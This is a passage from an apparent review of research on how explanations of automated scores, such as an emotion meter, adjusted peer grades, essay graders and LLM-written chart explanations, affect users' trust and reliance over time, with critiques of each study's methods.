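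An explanation can reassure users when the score is wrong. People's ratings of their own feelings are more reliable than a word-counting model's estimates, so when the two differed by 3 points, the E-meter had probably made a mistake. People who saw such a mistake thought poorly of the meter when it showed only the gauge, but were more forgiving when it also showed coloured words, although the score was no better.

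The more moderate ratings may have been a fairer judgement of the E-meter, because the researchers asked how accurate it was, not whether this particular score was right. All 41 people used the same mediocre model, so anyone who rated it 7 after one lucky score was too generous. The colours gave people more evidence than a single result. But a user deciding whether to accept a score needs to notice when it is wrong, and the colours seem to have made wrong scores harder to tell from right ones.

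### Showing the detail in stages

Springer and Whittaker took their results as a reason to control when users see an explanation. In the shorter paper, they suggest that a tool could detect when a score has surprised the user and show an explanation only then.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, propose leaving the choice to the user. The E-meter would start with only the gauge and a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Each press would reveal more:

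1. A sentence saying that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
2. The few words that contributed most.
3. Further words that contributed to the score.
4. How the researchers collected the data, or a summary of the model.

The idea came partly from a student who pressed the button, saw the coloured words and tried to press it again. The student wanted bullet points on why the meter worked as it did. Others found even one layer of explanation too much and wanted to see only the words that carried strong emotion.

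The same paper reports an experiment in which 74 people used both versions of the E-meter. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred it, and their trust in the two versions did not differ. Thirteen people called the colours distracting, although ratings of mental workload on a standard questionnaire showed no difference.

Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said it took the whole text into account, not just individual words. This was false, since both versions used the same weights. They could keep believing it because the gauge never showed them a misread word. By contrast, one user of the coloured version could not overlook the meter marking "isolated" as unimportant when it expressed the most negative thought in the text.

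The main objection to showing detail in stages is that it removes evidence people need to catch faulty scores. The researchers themselves describe the benefit as "simplified feedback that hides potential system errors". Hiding small errors may be reasonable if the aim is to keep people comfortable with a tool that works well.

A button also helps only if the user wants to press it. In a later experiment in *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, Springer (2019) found that people spent more time on an explanation when the score violated their expectations. This suits a button, because people who want detail will look for it. But a student who expects a 75 and gets a faulty 75 has no reason to press it. Explaining only surprising scores would be worse, because that student would have no button, and a student with a surprising faulty score would automatically get an explanation that might reassure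 them.

Springer and Whittaker recognise part of this problem, writing that users' false assumptions about a tool need correcting and that designers must draw attention to errors that could have serious consequences. They had not tested either proposal against the alternatives. A tool could perhaps show warnings automatically but give most of its reasons only when the user clicks a button. In the apartment price experiments, a message about an unusual layout made people depart further from the model's inflated price.

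### Adjusted grades in an online course

Nothing depended on the score in the E-meter study. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), tested explanations on learners in a large online course whose grades counted towards a certificate. The learners graded one another's essays, and software then adjusted the grades because some people mark more harshly or less reliably than others.

Kizilcec got the idea from a similar problem in a university class. Students were upset because some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, then became upset again when they saw both the original and the corrected grades.

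In the experiment, 103 learners graded their own essays and others'. Each then received an adjusted peer grade with one of three explanations. The shortest said only that the grade came from their peers. The second added a paragraph on how the software corrected for harsh, generous and unreliable graders. The third also showed the individual peer grades and how the software had adjusted them.

Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust rating from 0 to 6. He counted a learner's expectations as violated if the grade they gave themselves was more than 2 points above the one they received.

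| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual peer grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among learners who saw only their grade, those with a disappointing grade trusted the system over a point less than the others. This difference disappeared among learners who were given an explanation of the grading procedure, but returned among those who were shown the individual grades. Trust also fell as the gap between expected and received grades grew in the first and third groups (correlations of −0.59 and −0.55), but not in the second.

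Kizilcec concludes that an interface should offer neither too little information nor too much. However, the third explanation differed from the second in more than length. The second described how the grading worked in general, while the third was a local explanation that also showed learners who had given them a low mark. A longer description of the procedure might not have had that effect.

The second explanation also probably worked without learners checking that the method was sound. They read that the software used "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few people outside statistics would understand. They also read that the adjustment dealt with harsh graders, which is what a disappointed learner would hope to hear. The same explanation could have been equally reassuring if the software had made a mistake.

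The reassurance may still have been justified. E-meter users could check the score against their own feelings, but learners who expected a higher grade may have overrated their own essay. According to earlier research that Kizilcec cites, such adjustments can improve the accuracy of peer grades by 30%. The experiment didn't compare the learners' grades with an instructor's, so we can't tell whether the explanation made people trust accurate grades, inaccurate ones or both.

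Among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, trust was about half a point lower with the procedure than without it. This resembles the E-meter result, but Kizilcec found no significant effect in this group. The study divided 103 people among six cells, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

### Later studies of students and essay graders

Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, tested two explanations they had designed with students' help. One was a text about how the essay grader worked, and the other gave the grader's accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade had a large influence, especially how far it was from the grade students had estimated for themselves.

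This supports Kizilcec's finding that expectations matter, but not the idea that a general explanation will restore trust. The two studies may be compatible, because Kizilcec also found no overall effect of the amount of explanation, only an effect that depended on the gap. Both explanations in the later study were general, so neither would have shown a student why her own essay got a 62. The study did not test what effect a local explanation would have.

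By contrast, learners in *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* trusted a language model's essay scores more once they knew how SHAP works. The increase did not depend on their computational thinking, the ability to break down problems as a programmer would, but trust was highest among learners with a moderate level of this skill.

The gain in trust might have come from understanding SHAP, or from the impression that an established mathematical method supports the explanation. Some of the data scientists who accepted suspicious charts trusted them for the second reason. Learning how SHAP divides up a score doesn't show whether the score is right, so a rise in trust after such a lesson needs another justification.

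### What 90 studies have in common

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. The abstract calls this moderate, but the paper's scale classes correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. "Weak" is the better description, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in trust.

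The studies' results also vary widely around the average. The authors estimate that 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Judging by the spread they report, the true correlation in a given setting could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4.

The studies had little in common except the two words in their titles, abstracts or keywords. They covered data governance, bias, interface design and several other subjects. About a third used SHAP, LIME or similar methods, and others used models simple enough to read directly. Most measured trust with questionnaires.

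Atf and Lewis selected studies that reported statistics such as correlation coefficients and the reliability of their questionnaires. Such studies often ask the same people how explainable they find a system and how much they trust it. People who like a product may rate it highly on both, even if its explanations didn't affect their trust. The pooled correlation therefore can't show how much trust would rise if a developer added an explanation.

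A single average is also a poor way to measure the effects in the E-meter and peer grading studies. If an explanation raises trust by a point among disappointed users and lowers it by a point among satisfied ones, a study with equal numbers of both will find no effect. If the tool in another study makes more mistakes, more users will be disappointed, and the same explanation will appear to increase trust.

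### Charts explained by a language model

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) found a more consistent gain. The researchers had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of charts of the kind that SHAP and LIME produce. The charts came from seven settings, including credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. Each of 128 people recruited online saw all seven charts twice, once with the written explanation and once without, in varying order.

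| Average rating out of 5 | Chart only | Chart and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Trust rose in all seven settings, though the gain in one was not statistically significant. It rose about as much with local explanations as with general ones, and it rose most among people who rarely used explanation tools. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but the results for this group were nearly the same. An earlier round with 63 people and an older language model, GPT-4o, had similar results.

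In the researchers' statistical model, a gain in perceived understanding accounts for 0.24 of the 0.26-point gain in trust. But people rated both trust and understanding after looking at the same page, so a convincing text could have raised both ratings without one causing the other. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have understood the charts better or only felt that they did. The study had no comprehension test that could distinguish the two.

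Some of the added trust may have come from favourable evidence in the explanations, rather than from help with reading the chart. The researchers had instructed the language model to present the charts as support for human decisions and to mention any known improvements in accuracy. For the circuit boards, participants read that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. To test whether such figures increased trust, the researchers would have to compare explanations with and without them.

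Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the six-part text, or it may have saved them time puzzling over the chart. How helpful they found the explanations was unrelated to how much their trust or understanding rose.

The researchers didn't test whether people could tell good predictions from faulty ones, or whether they would act on the predictions. They recommend adding tests of comprehension, error detection and reliance, especially where much is at stake.

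### Why higher trust is not in itself a success

A rise in average trust can be good or bad, depending on how accurate the scores are. Suppose a school adds explanations to its essay grader, and students' average trust rises from 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5. If the grader is better than students had thought, this is an improvement. If its scores are often wrong, the explanations have made students less wary when they were right to be wary.

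Atf and Lewis make a related distinction between trust and trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A developer can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy. They contrast raising trust in this way with giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide how much to trust the system, which may well lower their trust.

An explanation can also leave average trust almost unchanged while changing how much trust depends on the score, so a researcher who compares only averages can miss its effect. In the E-meter regression, with the two coefficients swapped, if half of the users have a gap of 0 and half a gap of 3, average perceived accuracy is 4.9 with the gauge alone and 4.7 with coloured words. But with the gauge alone, people rate the meter about 4 points higher after a good score than after a bad one, and with coloured words only about 1 point higher.

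Trust can also have consequences beyond a single decision. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) warn that making algorithmic scores transparent without other measures can encourage people to defer to automated systems and create feedback loops.

The school could learn more by showing students some correct scores and some deliberately wrong ones, with and without explanations, and asking how far they trust each score and whether they would appeal against it. It would then tell them which scores were wrong. An explanation that works should widen the difference in trust and willingness to appeal between correct and wrong scores, even if average trust falls.

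## Trust over repeated use

If one score in 20 is faulty, a student who submits an essay every week has a 54% chance of receiving at least one faulty score in 15 weeks, and a 95% chance after 60 scores. She is unlikely to notice every fault, and the ones she notices may not be typical. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which students were less likely to notice an automated grader's mistake when it had marked their answer as correct. Mistakes in her favour may therefore do little to lower her trust.

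A user's first few scores may affect how she sees later ones, she may stop reading the explanations, and the school may install a new version of the grader halfway through the term. Most experiments on trust over time give people a series of cases in one sitting, so they show how trust responds to good and bad advice but not what happens once using the tool has become a habit.

### Twenty criminal cases in one sitting

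In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023), people estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. The AI was accurate for some participants and inaccurate for others, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract. Participants trusted the accurate AI more, and their trust in it rose over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations made no overall difference to trust, but they increased trust in the accurate AI.

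*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) adds results on reliance. Participants estimated each case's sentence first without the AI's advice and then with it. They relied more on the accurate AI, and over the 20 cases trust rose while reliance held steady. A replication had similar results. Human-like explanations made participants rely more on the AI only when it was accurate, which is what a good explanation should do. But everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted the accurate AI as much without one.

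In the longer paper, Kahr and colleagues also report that people's trust during earlier cases was related to both their trust and their reliance during later ones, and that earlier reliance was related to later trust. Some people are more trusting than others throughout, which would produce part of this pattern even if no case affected the next.

### How quickly trust returns after an error

In another single-sitting experiment, *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) varied when the AI made a mistake. Their 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice. Stated trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors and also recovered. The researchers suggest that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

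This tolerance makes more sense for isolated errors than for systematic ones. If a grader misreads one unusual essay, the student is right to trust its next score as much as before. But if it overrates every padded essay, it will repeat the error, and by then she may have stopped looking for it.

Kahr's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), adds an experiment on delivery planning with four sessions over two weeks, in which the AI's performance changed. Across the dissertation's studies, people did not always adapt well to such changes. Some early experiences had a lasting influence on their behaviour, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a while. Familiarity also made people more tolerant of errors, and Kahr notes that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

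### Familiar reasons for wrong predictions

In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, Tang and Bosch (2025) tested whether trust depends on the inputs, or features, that an explanation mentions. In one sitting, 179 American college students predicted whether other students had passed or failed a course, saw the model's prediction and then decided again. The explanations became more detailed in stages, from basic information to a ranking of the features and then SHAP charts.

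Experts designed some of the features, such as the number of test scores above the class average. Two programs, Featuretools and TSFRESH, generated the rest. Featuretools produced fairly recognisable features, such as a count of submitted assignments, while TSFRESH produced features such as the correlation of a line drawn through average numbers of mouse clicks. Participants saw plain-English descriptions of all the features, and the models built on each set were about equally accurate.

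| Features | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct predictions rejected | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-made | 2.41 | 0.88 | 8.71 |
| Featuretools | 2.34 | 1.76 | 7.89 |
| TSFRESH | 1.81 | 3.42 | 6.77 |

Students accepted significantly more wrong predictions with expert-made features than with TSFRESH features. They accepted almost as many with Featuretools as with the experts' features, so familiarity probably mattered more than who had made the features. Understandable reasons made students more willing to accept predictions in general, including wrong ones.

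The paper gives the first column as a count out of 9 wrong predictions, which would mean that students accepted only about 27% of them with expert-made features. This seems to be a mistake, because every response belongs in one of the three columns and each row adds up to 12, although the paper gives the total as 36. If 3 of the 12 predictions were wrong, students accepted about 80% of the wrong ones with expert-made features and 60% with TSFRESH. They would also have made 9 appropriate responses by always following the model, more than any group made.

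Tang and Bosch conclude that trust was stable and that first impressions tend to last. Initial trust was highest for expert-made features, at 3.42 out of 5, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the three kinds of features. This test would miss a rise or fall common to all three, but it does show that seeing more of the model did not close the gap in trust between them.

### Seeing a fault without being able to correct it

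Someone who uses a tool every week will want its mistakes to stop. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments, each with 180 people, that tested explanations with and without a way to respond to them. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a program had labelled as hockey or baseball, a task like the one in the explanatory debugging study. The program gave labels, not scores, and a session took about 23 minutes.

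Half the participants saw each email with its three most influential words highlighted. Some participants could not give feedback, some corrected or confirmed each label, and others named three words the program should use. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the program would learn from it after the 20 emails.

In the first experiment, the program had learned from only 16 emails and got 5 of the 20 wrong. Afterwards, participants rated how frustrated they would feel if they had to use it:

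| Share who expected to feel frustrated | No feedback | Correcting labels | Naming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. The two effects were largely independent, so people who saw explanations but could not give feedback had the worst experience.

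Participants' comments suggest that the faults they saw mattered more than being unable to fix them. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected that being unable to fix the faults would frustrate people. The program made the same mistakes for both groups, but 81% of participants who saw explanations described it as not good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw no explanations.

An explanation can make a single mistake look likely to recur. If a program files a hockey email in the baseball folder, the user may put it down to bad luck. But if she sees that the program treats "ice" as a baseball word, she can expect the same mistake whenever that word appears. Being able to correct the program gives her some hope that the mistake won't happen again, but if she can't correct it, it makes sense for her to trust the program less.

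The lower trust was partly justified, since the program was wrong in a quarter of cases. But the highlighting may also have made the program look worse than it was, because the highlighted words sometimes counted towards the other label.

Giving feedback increased people's trust in the program, but the program did not change while they used it, so that trust depended on the promise of later improvement. When the researchers later applied the feedback, the program's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.6% with corrected labels and to 86.2% with suggested words. Explanations did not affect how useful the feedback was. A tool that ignored feedback could have gained the same trust on the first day, but its users would probably notice after a few weeks.

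Many people expected the program to improve whether or not they had helped it, including 76% of those who named words, 59% of those who corrected labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback. Explanations had no significant effect on this expectation. When the researchers showed participants an email that the program had got wrong, 53% of those who had given no feedback thought the program would now get it right. Only 13% of this group correctly explained that it would not improve because it had nothing to learn from.

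The second experiment used a program that had learned from 200 emails and got two of the 20 wrong. Neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. Of the people who saw explanations, 80% called the program good enough, compared with 65% of those who did not. Asking people to name words without showing them an explanation lowered trust compared with doing neither, perhaps because they did not know what the program needed.

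A school can at least let students report a missing page and have the essay scored again. It can also tell them whether the grader learns from such reports, so that they don't expect it to improve if it doesn't.

### A planning system that kept changing

For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. These experts had the longest experience with an AI of any participants in this research. They could clearly name the system's flaws, yet they had come to trust it. They probably knew by then which of its plans they needed to check.

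Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted this trust and made the system harder for the experts to understand and control. An update can do this even when it makes a tool more accurate, because some of what users have learned about the tool no longer applies.

Suppose the school changes its linear grader so that each word adds 0.03 points instead of 0.05, and raises the starting value from 57 to 65 so that the average essay still gets 71. A student with a 600-word essay and three mistakes used to get 81 and now gets 77. In her explanation, the contribution from length has fallen from +10 points to +6. Both explanations are faithful, but neither shows that the grader was updated, so she may think that it is inconsistent or that her writing has got worse. A note about the change would be more useful to her than either list of contributions.

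Users may also fail to notice an improvement. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) point out that when people can't judge an AI's accuracy, their trust may not recover even after the AI gets better.

The logistics experts sometimes overrode decisions that they knew, or could have known, were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. An efficient delivery plan can still give a driver an exhausting day. A researcher who looked only at how often the experts followed the system might have mistaken these overrides for distrust.

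Interviews like these rely on memory, and they reach only people who still use the system, who may be a minority of those who started. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) cites a ten-month field study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants continued after the first week. Suppose five of ten users rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and the other five rate it at 2, for an average of 3. If four of the users who gave a 2 quit, the average rises to about 3.7, although no one's trust has increased.

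### When users stop reading

Most participants in a study by Spillner and colleagues missed an instruction hidden in an explanation. The researchers think that people don't read explanations in detail when a task is easy and the AI's suggestion confirms their own view. If so, regular users will probably read less and less as they learn to predict a tool's scores. The study took place in one sitting, so it did not test this.

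Prompts that ask users to think before accepting an answer may become less effective over time too. De Jong (2026) argues in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that people may learn to click through them without thinking, as they do with repeated computer warnings. The warning about unusual apartments worked in a single session, but there is no evidence on whether it would still work after a month. Users will probably pay attention for longer if a tool shows warnings only when there is good reason to.

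### Field studies of sleep, fitness and writing tools

Very few field studies have followed users of explained scores for weeks. Several from 2025 and 2026 come close, but they either lack scores, lack a comparison between explanations, or measure something other than trust.

*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) followed 283 Estonian university students through 13 homework essays. For each essay, students asked a chatbot for comments, then wrote a sentence or two on whether these had helped. The share who said the comments gave them something to act on fell from 67% for the first essay to 43% for the last. Complaints that the AI had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% for the twelfth.

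The students may have become better at judging the comments, or just tired of the assignment. The researchers also changed the prompt after the fourth essay, and the default model behind ChatGPT, which most students used, changed during the semester. Detection software classified 8.5% of the first essays and 40.3% of the last as probably AI-generated, and a student who has not written an essay has little reason to study comments on it.

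Programming students also became more critical with time. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3% of students said they trusted a coding assistant more after first using it, and 16.9% said they trusted it less. After extended use, fewer students reported an increase in trust and more reported a decrease.

People who wear health trackers can compare each day's scores with how they feel. *Wearing Trust* (2026) describes how older adults learned to judge their wearables' readings over longer use. One believed a poor sleep rating on days when they felt tired, but otherwise said, "I won't take it too seriously." Another found the device accurate when they were running but odd when they were sitting. Like E-meter users who saw no coloured words, they judged the score by whether it matched their own impression.

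Comparing a reading with how one feels is a reasonable check, and it let people trust some functions more than others. But someone who dismisses every reading they can't feel will never learn anything new from the device. The check also isn't fully independent, because a low sleep score in the morning may make a person feel tired.

Users can also feel that a tracker helps them without benefiting from it. *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables* (2025) describes people who had worn an Oura ring, a sleep tracker, consistently for a year. They said that it had improved their sleep and habits, but their sleep data showed no improvement. The researchers suspect that users could not work out what the data meant for them, but acknowledge that the ring may have missed some changes in behaviour.

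Two more recent projects explain health data to the people it describes:

- *HiMe* (2026) tested a personal health agent with nine people for two months. Their average ratings at the end ranged from 4.00 to 4.67 out of 5 for different qualities. With ratings only from the end, the study can't show whether opinions rose or fell.
- *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) presents a tool that gives office workers explained feedback on their well-being. Its field study covered 17 people for between 10 and 28 workdays each, but the aim was to collect data, not to test the explanations.

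*Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) reports that a sleep chatbot had 11 active users at first and mostly between 4 and 9 a day later. The researchers describe engagement as stable because the downward trend was not statistically significant. With so few users, a real decline could easily go undetected, and the number of people who open an app is weak evidence of whether they trust it.

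Even researchers with access to a whole class may test explanations only once. Orgill and colleagues studied computer science students who had used an automated grader during their course. Near the end of the semester, the researchers gave 155 of these students a different grader for a single activity. They told about half of them how accurate the grader was and how many real answers it had been tested on. These students rated its accuracy higher than the others did (0.90 versus 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2), but were no more willing to have it grade a test. The same comparison over a full semester would have shown whether the effect lasted after the grader's first mistakes.

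*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that recent reviews find no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

### Whether users keep their own judgement

De Jong argues that even the studies that follow people for longer tend to neglect whether users can still reason well without the AI, and instead examine whether they rely on it appropriately. De Jong's examples include the legal experiments, the logistics interviews and the Lichess study, although the Lichess study did measure how accurately people played for themselves.

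Appropriate reliance on a system can hide a user's loss of skill. Suppose a teacher has used an accurate grader for a year and accepts its scores unless something looks wrong. Her trust matches its accuracy, and most of her grades are right. But if she has lost the habit of forming her own opinion of an essay, she will notice fewer of the faulty scores. Something similar may have happened in a single session of the apartment price pilot, where people who knew the formula began to give first estimates close to the model's.

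De Jong offers no new data on whether such a loss occurs and cites only indirect evidence, from two studies that did not follow people for months. In one, language models improved people's performance but left them overconfident about their own accuracy. In the other, physicians with access to a language model reasoned no better about diagnoses than those without it, although the model alone outperformed them.

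De Jong also doubts that prompts for reflection would solve the problem. Someone who thinks critically only when prompted may stop when the prompts disappear. Experts may find the prompts tedious, and employers who want quick decisions may remove them.

Researchers could test whether teachers who use an automated grader lose their own judgement by having them mark a set of essays without it at the start and end of a school year. A second group would mark by hand all year, to show how much teachers' marking changes without the grader. If half of the teachers using the grader also saw explanations of its scores, the study could show whether explanations help teachers keep their skill or only make the scores easier to accept.
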